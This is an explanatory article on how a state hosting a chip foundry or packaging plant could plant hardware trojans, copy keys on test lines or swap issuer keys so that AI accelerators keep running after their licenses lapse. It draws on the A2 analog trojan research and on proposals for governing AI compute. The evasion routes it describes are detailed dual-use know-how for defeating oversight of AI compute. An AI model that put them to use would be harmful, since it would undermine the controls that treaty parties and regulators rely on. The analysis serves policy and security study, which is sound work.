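# Hardware trojans planted at chip fabrication as a state's way around AI chip licensing

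## Chip licenses, chip making and hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's circuits that makes the chip misbehave. The risk arises because most companies that design advanced chips own no factories. They send their designs to a foundry, which manufactures chips from other companies' designs, and a packaging plant then joins the finished dies, memory and wiring into a usable chip package. The finished package contains tens or hundreds of billions of transistors, and the designer cannot quickly confirm that they match the design. Military buyers have worried about this for about twenty years, mainly because of espionage and sabotage.

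Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence through hardware would add license enforcement to AI accelerators, chips such as data-center GPUs that are designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Circuits and firmware (the low-level software that runs a device) would let a chip work fully only while it holds a valid license, which is a cryptographically signed permission.

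Suppose several governments agree on a chip licensing scheme, and the license for a cluster of ten thousand accelerators lapses. The chips should then slow down or stop. But the foundry that made them is in a country whose government wants the cluster to keep running, and that government was able to pressure the foundry's staff during production. Enforcement then depends on whether the government could have had a circuit added to make the chips ignore the lapsed license, and whether anyone else would find it.

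### How a chip license works

One version of the idea is called offline licensing. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, outlines a chip that needs an active license to operate, uses up the license as it performs operations, and throttles or turns off once it has done the work the license covers. The paper leaves the details open, but any signed permission has to work roughly as follows.

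An issuer, which could be a regulator, an exporter or a treaty body, decides how much work a particular chip may do. It writes a short message containing the chip's identity number, the allowance and a serial number. It then uses a secret number, the private key, to compute a digital signature from the message. The chip holds a linked number, the public key, and anyone who has this key can check whether a signature fits a message. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a signature that passes the check without the private key.

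The signed message can travel by any route, over a network or on a memory stick, because a thief or forger gains nothing by intercepting it. The chip checks that the signature is valid, that the identity number is its own and that it has not accepted the same serial number before (otherwise the owner could reuse one license forever). If all three checks pass, the chip adds the allowance to an internal meter, which runs down as the chip computes. At zero, the chip slows sharply or shuts off until it receives another license.

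A license could also limit time instead of use, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner cannot stop or set back, which is difficult when the owner controls the power supply. Metering work requires only a counter that keeps its value when the power is off. In both cases, the issuer has no connection to the chip and cannot revoke a license, so when it stops renewing, the owner can still use whatever is left of the current allowance. If a chip running at full load has an allowance of thirty days' work at that load, it can run for another twenty-nine days if the allowance was loaded the day before, or five if it was loaded twenty-five days before. CNAS considers this an advantage for the end user, who knows in advance how long the chip will run. However, an issuer that wants to be able to shut chips down quickly has to issue small allowances often.

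Choosing who holds the private key is more a political problem than a technical one, because the holder could switch off other people's data centers. The usual answer is m-of-n authorization, in which a license is valid only if at least *m* of *n* named parties have approved it. The chip can store *n* public keys and count the valid signatures on each license. Alternatively, the parties can split one private key into shares so that any *m* of them, but no fewer, can produce a signature.

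Under a 3-of-5 rule, two governments acting together cannot license their own chips. They also cannot block anyone else's licenses, because blocking takes *n* − *m* + 1 refusals, or three in this case. Under a 5-of-5 rule, a single government could let every license in the scheme expire by doing nothing. Raising *m* therefore makes a corrupt license harder to get but an abusive shutdown easier. To guard against abusive shutdowns, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not yet gone through formal peer review, that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action when a verification mechanism is also an enforcement tool. With licenses that expire, withholding a signature is itself the enforcement action, so that safeguard is a reason to set a lower *m*. Adding signers does not protect against a chip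 whose circuits skip the signature count.

### What exists and what is only proposed

Much of the technology that chip licensing would need is already in production for other purposes. Current AI accelerators have secure boot, in which a small program fixed in the silicon checks the firmware at power-on and loads it only if it has the manufacturer's signature. They also have attestation, which lets a remote party check a chip's identity and the software it has loaded. The chip reports both and signs the report with a private key unique to that chip. Baker and colleagues add Confidential Computing, which shields a customer's code and data from whoever runs the machine, and note that some versions of these features are common because they help with ordinary cybersecurity.

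Each Nvidia data-center GPU receives a digital certificate during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese article that draws on The Register. It reports that Nvidia's recent tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, uses the certificate to sign readings of power use, temperature, hardware state, configuration and network delay. Nvidia says more than 100,000 GPUs run the software, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, which also relays TechCrunch's caution that the software cannot by itself identify smuggled GPUs.

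A valid certificate shows only that the chip holds a key that somebody put there during manufacture, not that the circuits around the key match the design. Baker and colleagues list checking a scan of a chip's layout against its design code among the unsolved problems. They rate untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges for any verification that relies on features inside the chip.

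Licensing would add the meter and the shut-off to these existing parts. Some firms already do something similar, CNAS points out, by selling "operating licenses" that let them remotely deactivate certain chip features. But in late 2024 the think tank found no widely deployed way to stop an unauthorized person from using an AI chip after export. It also warned that commercial security features generally do not withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A government with both the data center and the foundry on its territory would have about as many resources as any attacker could.

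The Chip Security Act, a United States bill, is about where chips are, though people sometimes mistake it for a licensing law. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and the bill is meant to expose such diversion. One way to do this is a timed "ping", in which a server in a known place sends the chip a short message and waits for the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip within *ct*/2 of the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away.

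Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that he planned a bill directing regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing them from booting without a proper license under the export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 with Foster as a co-sponsor, mandates only the tracking. A version of the text that the House China Select Committee published comes closest to including the boot restriction. It would have the Commerce Secretary assess "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, alongside other safeguards, and develop requirements for any suitable mechanism that the assessment identifies.

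The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to *Chip Security Act* (2025), The Lobby News' running entry on the bill. The text allows security measures other than tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the definition of a "chip security mechanism", which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic on-site audits. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible ways to comply. An exporter might therefore satisfy the law with paperwork and visits, without changing the chip.

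*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of November 2026, House leaders of both parties had backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the Act needed to be included in the final package, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the package, though it has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

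Even tracking has met resistance. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could of course track its chips, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) explains that the Act would not give anyone the power to disable a diverted chip. For that, Foster plans a separate bill in 2027 that would require advanced GPUs to have a license to operate and to verify it before connecting. License enforcement for AI accelerators is therefore only a think-tank design and one legislator's intention so far. A new accelerator takes years to get from first design to volume production, so its designers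 would still have time to decide how much to trust the fabrication plant.

### From layout file to delivered chip

Engineers first describe a digital chip's behavior in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. Software translates this description into a network of very many standard cells, which are small ready-made logic circuits. Designers also buy whole blocks from other firms, such as the circuits that exchange data with memory. More software then places every cell and draws the wires between them. The result is a layout file, usually in the GDSII format, which gives the exact geometry of every layer of the chip. The designer sends this file to the foundry.

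Engineers alter the designer's file before the foundry prints it. Many features on an advanced chip are so small that light blurs them, so they distort the shapes beforehand to compensate. They also commonly fill empty areas with dummy metal to keep each layer flat. They then write the layers onto masks, plates that work somewhat like photographic negatives. Even masks that nobody has tampered with therefore differ from the designer's file in a vast number of places, so a simple comparison of the two is not enough to reveal a trojan.

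Fabs make chips on wafers, silicon discs 30 centimeters across. Machines coat the wafer, expose it through a mask, etch away some material and deposit more, in hundreds of steps that often take about three months. The transistors are at the bottom, and the wiring is above them in a stack of metal layers. A wafer holds only a few dozen dies of the largest accelerators. Every wafer that goes through the same masks gets the same patterns, so a change to a mask affects every chip made with it, whether or not the chip goes to the licensed cluster.

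Before the wafer is cut, a machine touches fine probes to each die, feeds in test patterns and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Test engineers choose the patterns to catch accidental defects, such as a broken wire or a transistor that never switches. The chips are tested again after packaging. Around the time of these tests, someone also writes unique data into each chip, including its identity number and the keys that attestation depends on and that licensing would also need.

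The packaging plant saws the wafer into dies. For an AI accelerator, it mounts one or more dies next to stacks of fast memory, on a base that connects them, and seals the package. Other companies solder the package to a board, build the board into a server and ship the server to a data center, where the owner installs firmware updates for years. A few states, chiefly Taiwan, host the foundries and packaging plants that can make and package the most advanced chips.

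### Where a trojan can enter

A trojan usually has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger detects a rare condition, such as a certain input value or a counter reaching a very high number. It then activates the payload, which might flip a stored bit, leak a key or disable part of the chip. The trigger helps the trojan pass testing, because a chip that misbehaved all the time would be rejected. Some trojans have no trigger and act continuously, which works if nobody measures the effect.

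The victim of a hardware trojan is normally the chip's owner, who may notice odd behavior and complain. Under chip licensing, the owner may welcome a trojan that keeps the chip working after its license lapses, or may have helped to arrange it. The victims are then those who declined to renew the license and believe that the cluster has stopped. Because the owner has no reason to report the trojan, detection falls to outsiders, who need permission or a treaty right to inspect the chips.

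Where evidence of a trojan could be found depends on when it was inserted. A trojan inserted during design, through a disloyal engineer, a bought-in block or corrupted design software, is already in the layout file. The foundry manufactures it faithfully, so comparing the silicon with the layout reveals nothing wrong, and reviewers have to catch it in the design itself. A trojan inserted during fabrication is introduced through the masks or the processing steps, so the layout file stays clean and the chip differs from it. After delivery, an attacker is mostly limited to changing the chip's surroundings, such as by adding a component to the board, swapping a part or altering firmware. Because these changes leave the silicon alone, they are easier to make and easier for an inspector with the right access to find.

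Research on fabrication mostly uses the untrusted-foundry model, which assumes that design and final testing are honest and only manufacturing may be hostile. The attacker has the complete layout file and controls the masks and the process. However, the attacker cannot alter what the designer intended and has to work out from geometry alone which of the billions of transistors matter, then fit the change into a finished layout without upsetting its timing or delaying the order. The defender has the original file and can choose its own tests, but has no golden chip, a chip known to be unaltered against which others could be compared, because every chip comes from the suspect plant.

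The model assumes that a trusted party does the final testing, which is too favorable to the defender in the case of AI accelerators. Designers often pay the packaging plant or a nearby contractor to do it, and the same people may handle the keys. A government with influence over both the foundry and that plant could influence how the chip is made and the tests meant to verify it.

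## What a state hosting a foundry or packaging plant can reach

Taiwan comes closest to hosting the whole process. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of the world's advanced logic (the dies that compute) and dominates the packaging of leading AI accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that inspectors enforcing a treaty would therefore have only a handful of plants to watch. The same concentration helps a state that wants to tamper, because a change at one plant could affect much of the world's supply. The tracking that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, would account for each chip but would not by itself check the circuits inside.

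### Where the plants are

TSMC aims to process 165,000 wafers a month with its 3-nanometer generation of technology and 125,000 a month with CoWoS, its main packaging method for AI accelerators, according to the research firm IDC's forecast *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026). South Korea's Samsung also runs a foundry business and has won orders for some AI accelerators, including Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU. In China, the foundry SMIC uses older technology to make the accelerators that Huawei designs.

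TSMC's Arizona plants already make chips for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and the company has pledged to invest $265 billion in the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026). The first Arizona fab uses 4-nanometer technology. The second was due to start receiving equipment in the last quarter of 2026 and the third in September 2027, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). TSMC wants 3-nanometer output from the second fab in 2027 and scheduled groundbreaking on a fifth phase for 4 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026).

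Taiwan still has most of the plants that TSMC is developing, 13 of nearly 20, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Chips made in Arizona also still depend on Taiwan. The first Nvidia GB300 GPUs from the Arizona fab had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, as Saleem reports in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (2026).

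An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies on top of a base die that connects them to the processor. Three firms make it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix of South Korea had 50 percent of HBM revenue, Samsung 33 percent and Micron of the United States 18 percent, according to the rounded Counterpoint Research figures in 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. China's CXMT has become the fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM. A Counterpoint analyst says in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) that it is still unclear how much CXMT will invest in HBM.

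Packaging is moving to the United States more slowly than wafer production. TSMC plans to open an advanced packaging plant in Arizona by 2029, its first outside Taiwan, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*. Amkor, an American packaging firm, expects to start production nearby in early 2028 and has signed a ten-year agreement to sell TSMC packaging and testing services there. In New York, GlobalFoundries is due to start making interposers, the slices of silicon that connect the dies in a package, in the first half of 2028. Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* predicts a complete American supply chain by 2029 or 2030, except for memory, which will come from Asia for a while. Intel offers a rival packaging method, EMIB-T, and is preparing to produce it at scale for customers' 2027 products, according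 to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*.

If these plans hold, the United States will host every stage by about 2030, and its government would probably also issue some of the licenses. Other parties to the scheme would then have as much reason to distrust chips from Arizona as the United States would have to distrust chips from a plant under a rival's influence.

### What the foundry holds

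The foundry has the layout file, the masks, and the settings of every machine that processes the wafers. If it also does the first round of electrical tests, it has the test program. It does not normally have the design code, in which engineers give circuits readable names, and it does not need the keys that sign firmware or licenses.

Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, distinguish three ways to alter a finished layout: adding circuits, removing them, or replacing little-used ones. They concentrate on additions because they knew of no removal or replacement that was both hard to detect and easy for the attacker to control. An addition needs free space on the transistor layer and a route for a wire to an important part of the chip. The foundry can't enlarge the die to create space because the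 customer would quickly notice, and moving existing circuits aside risks upsetting the chip's timing or delaying the order. The attacker therefore depends on gaps the designer left. Designers can't easily close all of them because a completely filled layer leaves too little room for the wiring.

A foundry may also be able to influence a chip's design before the layout file exists, because it often supplies the library of standard cells for its manufacturing process. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (Saravanan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) studies a supplier that hides malicious behavior inside the cells. The paper's software generated working trojans for open-source test designs of several sizes. The work was done on design files, not manufactured chips. It still exposes a weakness in the untrusted-foundry model, because an honest designer who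 uses altered cells sends off a compromised layout file.

Within the foundry, the people most likely to notice a change are those who prepare the mask data, inspect the masks or investigate when too many dies fail. The customer's engineers study test results, speed, power use and the share of working dies, but they do not normally examine the chip's layers. A trojan that kept these figures within their usual range could get through ordinary production unnoticed, whether the foundry put it in every chip or used a second set of masks to put it in only part of an order.

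### Memory, packaging and final test

Memory differs because the manufacturer is also the designer. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron sell finished stacks, so an accelerator company has no layout file to compare the memory dies with. It can test capacity, speed and error rates, but a trojan need not affect any of these. The base die is also becoming more capable, which makes it a more useful place to hide a trojan. Samsung makes its latest base dies in its own 4-nanometer foundry process, according to 박. TSMC's first Arizona fab uses the same generation of technology for processors.

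Integrators buy ready-made chiplets, small dies that share a package, largely to avoid designing and verifying them. This hides those stages from the integrator, and Shayan, Basu and Karri (2020) warn in *Security Assessment of Interposer-based Chiplet Integration* that these are the stages in which designers normally add protections against trojans. They suggest using functionally diverse chiplets to detect and thwart a malicious one.

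In the CoWoS process, the packaging plant takes the interposer, which already carries the dies and memory, and mounts it on a base called a substrate. The plant needs the interposer design, the package drawings and the dies, but not the processor's layout file. Its staff would struggle to alter a finished die, but they could substitute a different one, add a small extra one or fit a changed interposer. X-ray images taken to check the joints might show an extra die. If a substitute die had the same outline and connections as the original, the designer's engineers would probably find it only by opening the package, which they do mainly when a chip has failed.

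More than one company may handle these steps. Zeng writes that ASE, a Taiwanese firm, takes on some of the substrate work and wafer testing that TSMC has no capacity for. Firms based in Taiwan and China together hold over 70 percent of the world market for outsourced packaging and testing, although that figure covers all kinds of chips, not just AI accelerators.

The test line matters most for the security of chips' private keys. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies protecting the chip's private key as the main security problem for remote location checks, because anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location. If a test machine writes that key into the chip, whoever controls the machine can keep a copy. A chip can instead generate its own private key and never release it, but somebody at the plant still has to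 certify that the matching public key came from a genuine chip.

Stealing a chip's key does not help a state forge licenses, because the issuer signs them with its own key. The issuer's public keys are a more useful target if they are written into the chip on the test line rather than fixed in the masks. A state could then replace them with its own keys and sign its own licenses without any trojan. The attack would be clumsy, however, because the altered chip would reject the first genuine license it received.

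### Trojans in interposers and chiplets

A lithography machine can expose at most about 850 square millimeters at once. TSMC already produces packages five times that size and plans to reach nine and then fourteen times, according to Asianet Newsable. The current packages therefore have more than 4,000 square millimeters for dies and the connections between them.

A passive interposer contains only wiring and simple parts such as capacitors. An active one also contains transistors, so it can process the signals that cross it. To hide a trojan in a supposedly passive interposer, a plant would have to add the steps that form transistors, and an inspector who found even one transistor would have strong evidence of tampering. A trojan would be easier to hide in an active interposer, which is supposed to contain transistors. According to *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026),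 manufacturers typically make active interposers with older technology, such as 65 or 90 nanometers. Many more states have plants that can do this than have plants that can manufacture the processor die.

A trojan in one chiplet can also interfere with other chiplets. *Hardware Trojan Threats to Cache Coherence in Modern 2.5D Chiplet Systems* (Chacon, Williams and colleagues, 2022) simulated a processor with 64 cores spread over eight chiplets, one of which contained a trojan. Cores that share memory store temporary copies of the data they are using and exchange messages under a set of rules, known as cache coherence, to keep those copies consistent. The rules determine which core may write at a given moment, but not whether its program may access the data. By sending messages that were valid under these rules, the trojan took control of data belonging to a program on another chiplet, and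 that program later read back a 5 at the start of a list where it had written a 1.

This result came from a software simulation, and the researchers gave the trojan its target address in advance. The simulated machine was a general-purpose processor, so an AI accelerator with different rules for sharing memory might not have the same weakness. Still, the experiment suggests that a clean main die is not enough to make a chip secure. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) likewise warns that one malicious chiplet may compromise the whole system.

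For now, most packages involve fewer companies than this research assumes. Williams and colleagues note that one firm designs nearly all the chiplets in an existing package and another manufactures them, although they expect designers to start mixing chiplets from several suppliers. Having fewer suppliers leaves fewer places to insert a trojan, but a state with influence over the one manufacturer could reach every chiplet.

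Much of the research on interposers treats them as a defense. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures* proposes an interposer that checks all messages between untrusted chiplets and is the only component that needs trusted fabrication. But an interposer that carries every message is also a good place for a hostile packaging plant to read or change them. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019) acknowledges in a footnote that tampering may be a concern in advanced packaging too. None of these studies built a hostile interposer, so the evidence for such an attack is weaker than for trojans in ordinary dies.

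Unlike a change to the main die, an interposer trojan has direct access only to signals that travel between dies. If one die checks the license signature, keeps the meter and controls the shut-off, the signals involved never cross the interposer. They do cross it if the designer puts the license check on a separate security chip or stores the meter in outside memory. The designer would then need to encrypt and authenticate the messages so that a changed or repeated one fails a check.

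### Orders, insiders and ownership

A government that wants any of these changes has to get people inside a company to make or allow them. It can order the company to cooperate, recruit employees without the company's knowledge, or use its power as an owner. How many people have to know depends on which method it chooses.

A government order goes first to senior managers and their lawyers. To alter a processor die, they would need to involve the people who prepare the mask data, those who inspect the masks and probably the engineers responsible for that customer's product, who would otherwise investigate any odd results. The government could have its own specialists work out what to change. At a minimum, a few people in four or five groups would know about the alteration. Others could work on the wafers without knowing, since masks look much the same to the person loading them.

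Countries differ in how easily their laws let the state compel a foundry or packaging plant to help. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A company elsewhere might challenge an order in court, though secrecy rules could keep its customers from learning of the order.

A government that recruits insiders can keep the operation secret from management, but it must still get past the company's own controls. To change the die, it would need a source for the layout file and at least one person able to change the mask data. It would also need someone among the inspectors, unless it was confident they would miss the change. Copying keys from a test line could take only one person if the machines expose the keys.

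TSMC's routine monitoring has caught insiders before. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over the theft of the company's 2-nanometer secrets after it detected unauthorized activity. That case involved copying files. Changing production data should be harder because other employees work with the result. But one case can't show how many insiders go unnoticed.

A state that owns shares can vote for directors, and with a large enough stake it can choose the managers and have them place trusted people in the right teams. Roughly the same technical groups would have to know about the trojan as under a legal order, but the managers would be less likely to resist. State-owned companies and a state chip fund are among SMIC's largest shareholders, so the Chinese government both hosts and partly owns a foundry that makes Huawei's accelerators. Taiwan's government has long held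 only a little over 6 percent of TSMC, and the United States government took about 10 percent of Intel in August 2025. Neither stake is large enough to control the company against the wishes of its other shareholders.

The more people involved in planting a trojan, the greater the chance that one of them tells outsiders. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programs and interviews likely to be effective ways to verify AI agreements, including claims about chip production. If so, an order or an owner's instruction is riskier than a well-placed insider because it involves more people, at least after the chips have shipped and the company's controls no longer matter.

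### Hosting a plant is not the same as controlling it

A Taiwanese company runs the Arizona fabs, partly with engineers it sent from Taiwan. An American order would have to go through local managers who answer to headquarters in Hsinchu. If the company prepares its masks in Taiwan, the Arizona staff may never handle the files in which a change would be easiest to make. Taiwan's government could affect chips made in Arizona through the headquarters, despite having no authority there.

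According to Observer, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that if TSMC used capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip plant, TSMC would have to operate the factory, whoever owned it. Musk says Terafab will run its own facilities. Who operates the plant would matter more to a treaty inspector than who owns it, because the operator decides who can change a mask or a machine setting.

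Control over GlobalFoundries' work is even more divided. Its New York plant is under American jurisdiction, but its majority owner has long been Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. Its interposers will go into packages that TSMC's customers design. None of these parties could quietly give orders to all the others.

Foreign investors hold most of TSMC's shares, and they could lose a great deal if sabotage were proven, because the company's business depends on customers trusting it with their designs. This gives managers a strong reason to resist a state order to sabotage chips, but shareholders can't see what happens on the production line. Customers see more of it, because large chip designers audit their suppliers and work with the plant's engineers for months while a new product goes into production. They would ask about unexplained delays or changes in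 output. But their audits mainly cover quality, confidentiality and delivery, and an auditor who tours the plant and reviews who has access to the mask data may still not learn whether a few extra transistors are on the wafer.

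## The A2 trojan and other circuits planted during fabrication

A few extra transistors can give an ordinary program complete control of a processor. Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan demonstrated this in *A2* (2016) with a trojan whose trigger is about the size of one standard cell. Researchers still compare new trojans with A2 a decade later because it responds only to a rare event yet takes up little space, a combination earlier designs could not achieve. A foundry could also change the silicon inside existing transistors, which adds no circuitry, or fit ordinary digital logic into the gaps in a finished layout.

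### How A2 works

A trojan that has to get through testing must wait for something that testers will not do by accident. It can monitor a wire that rarely switches between 0 and 1, and fire only after counting many switches in quick succession. But a digital counter takes up a lot of space. It needs a storage cell for every binary digit of the count, plus circuitry to add one at each step, recognize the target number, and return to zero when the switching stops. Yang and colleagues designed a digital equivalent of their trojan for comparison, and it needed 91 cells.

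A2 instead stores the count as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. Each time the chosen wire switches, a little charge flows in and the capacitor's voltage rises. Charge also leaks out constantly, so the voltage stays near zero while the wire is inactive. When the wire switches often enough, charge arrives faster than it leaks away, the voltage passes a threshold, and the payload forces one stored bit to a new value. Engineers call such a circuit analog because it uses the whole range of voltages, whereas a digital circuit recognizes only 0 and 1.

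Because the capacitor leaks, the trojan can fire only if the wire switches often enough. If, near the threshold, each switch adds a charge *q* and the capacitor loses a charge *L* every second, the wire must switch more than *L*/*q* times a second. Below that rate the trojan never fires, however long the chip runs. A digital counter would add up scattered events over months and eventually reach its target, unless the attacker included still more logic to reset it.

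In the Michigan design, the stored bit records whether the processor is running an ordinary program or the operating system, which can read and change everything. When the trojan changes the bit, the ordinary program gains the operating system's powers. This payload requires one more small gate (a simple logic circuit). Yang and colleagues note that the same trigger would work with other payloads, such as one that leaks information or makes the chip fail.

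An unusual but harmless program might switch a single wire fast enough to fire the trojan. The team therefore designed a second version that monitors two wires and fires only if both capacitors fill. The best choice is a pair of wires that normal software does not drive together. This version takes more space, and each capacitor has to hold its charge while the program drives the other wire.

The digital equivalent of A2's trigger uses 91 cells instead of one but takes up only about thirty times the area, 382 square micrometers compared with about 13, because A2's single cell is large. It measures 6.4 by 2 micrometers and is eight times as wide as one of the smallest gates. The smallest earlier digital trojan with the same effect used 25 gates and 80 square micrometers, but it took only two rare events to trigger, while A2 typically takes about ten in quick succession.

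### The Michigan chips

Yang and colleagues paid a foundry to make the chip because they could not show by simulation alone that the whole attack worked. Processor simulators treat every wire as 0 or 1, so they miss what happens in the capacitor. Simulating the voltages precisely is too slow for an entire processor over thousands of clock cycles.

Yang and colleagues chose the OR1200, an open-source processor that can run Linux but is much simpler than the processors in PCs. The chip used 65-nanometer technology and had an area of 2.1 square millimeters, and the trigger covered about six millionths of that area. According to the slides for their talk, they ordered 100 chips from a popular offshore manufacturer at $5,000 to $10,000 per square millimeter. Fabrication took three months, and building real chips added a year to the project.

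They tested ten of the chips at six temperatures from −25 to 100 degrees Celsius. On each chip they ran a program that made the chosen wire switch rapidly, then checked whether the stored bit had changed. The one-wire and two-wire trojans both worked on every chip at every temperature. Neither trojan activated when the researchers ran five ordinary programs from MiBench, a collection of standard test programs for small processors, at the same temperatures.

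The trojan worked in all ten chips tested, but it could still fail in a fair number of chips in a larger batch. If it failed in a quarter of all chips, it would still work in all ten chips picked at random about 6 percent of the time. Five programs are also a small sample of what a processor might run in its lifetime, but an attacker can check many more without a chip, because an ordinary digital simulation shows how often any wire switches. In one such simulation, about 3 percent of the processor's wires hardly ever switched, so the team had plenty to choose from.

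Heat makes the trojan harder to fire because a hot capacitor leaks faster, so the wire has to switch faster and more times. To measure this, the team placed separate copies of the trigger outside the processor, where instruments could reach them directly. At room temperature, these copies fired after 7 to 14 switches on average, depending on the version and the switching rate. At the slowest rate in one set of measurements, the smaller version did not fire on two of the ten chips.

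An attacker at a foundry would not normally get a trial run, so the attack depends on how well simulation predicts these tiny leaks. In each of six comparisons, the simulated number of switches was within two of the measured average. The simulation was less accurate about how long a trigger stays active once its wire goes quiet. One version stayed active for about 5 microseconds instead of the predicted 25. That was still long enough for the two-wire trojan to work, but a design with less margin might have failed.

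### What the experiment took for granted

Yang and colleagues used the untrusted-foundry model and also assumed that the attacker does not know which tests the finished chips will face. Like any added circuit, the trojan needs a gap in the layout. It is so small that a gap is easy to find unless the designer has deliberately left too little room.

Working cells usually cover only 60 to 70 percent of a digital layout, and design software puts filler cells, which have no logical function, in the gaps. The team's OR1200 layout was 80 percent full and still had space. Designers also scatter spare cells around a chip for late repairs. *TroLLoc* (2024), a paper on protecting layouts, warns that an attacker can remove most of these cells without disturbing the chip's main function.

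Finding the right wire and the right stored bit is harder than finding space. The Michigan team turned the OR1200's design code into a layout themselves, so they knew which wire carried which signal. A foundry receives only the layout's shapes, but Yang and colleagues argue that it could still find both, because standard checking software can convert a layout back into a list of cells and connections. Simulating that list would show which wires rarely change value. Identifying a particular bit takes more work because the list has no meaningful names. The team found it by simulating programs that made the bit change at known times and looking for a cell that changed at the same times.

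The A2 experiment used a processor whose manual and design code are public, not an unfamiliar design with confidential documentation. It is therefore strong evidence that A2 works once it is in the right place, but much weaker evidence that a foundry could find that place in a secret design. A conspirator in the design company could supply the missing information, but the operation would then no longer be confined to the foundry.

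The attacker also has to run a program on the finished chip, although the program needs no special privileges. This is difficult if the chip belongs to the victim, but trivial if the chip's owner wants the trojan to fire. Yang and colleagues expected that code in a web page could also trigger A2, as could an outside event such as a radar detecting a certain type of aircraft, but they tested neither.

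"A2: Analog Malicious Hardware" predicts that larger processors would be easier targets in one respect, because they have more wires that are normally quiet. But they also have several copies of the same calculating unit, and a program may not be able to control which copy does its work, so it might not use the one with the trojan attached. The paper also considers 65-nanometer technology unfavorable for A2, because a very thin insulating layer in its transistors lets charge escape. Older technologies have thicker layers, and newer ones use better insulating materials. If this is right, the capacitor could be easier to design in newer chips, but the paper's experiment did not test this.

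The researchers put the trojan into their own design before sending it to the manufacturer, which made the chip as ordered. The experiment therefore didn't test whether someone at a foundry could secretly change a customer's file or get altered masks past inspectors.

### Analog trojans since A2

In *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (2018), Hou, He and colleagues repeated the demonstration on a larger chip. The team, from Tsinghua University and the University of Florida, added an A2-type trojan to their own processor, which runs instructions written for ARM, the most common family of processors in mobile devices. SMIC, the Chinese foundry, made the chip with its 130-nanometer technology. The trojan occupied 2.6 millionths of the area of the 9.2 by 6.5 millimeter chip. When a test program made the chosen wire switch rapidly, the trojan changed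 a stored value from 0 to 1. In simulation it needed about 180 switches, far more than the Michigan version, which should make it less likely to fire by accident.

The same chip contained a monitor to detect the trojan. It counts how often a guarded wire switches within a fixed period and interrupts the processor if the count is suspiciously high. The monitor detected the trojan in tests on the finished chip, but the researchers had guarded the wire they had connected the trojan to. A foundry with the layout file could look for the monitor and pick a wire that it does not guard. Hou and colleagues propose selecting the guarded wires after manufacture, when the foundry can no longer respond, but their chip did not include that feature.

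A2 needs a wire that is quiet in normal use. *SPICED* (2024) describes a later trojan, DELTA, which can be attached to any wire because it includes a circuit that generates brief pulses. *SPICED* is mainly about detecting analog trojans in a design's list of components and connections before the design goes to the foundry, so its method could not catch a trojan that the foundry inserted.

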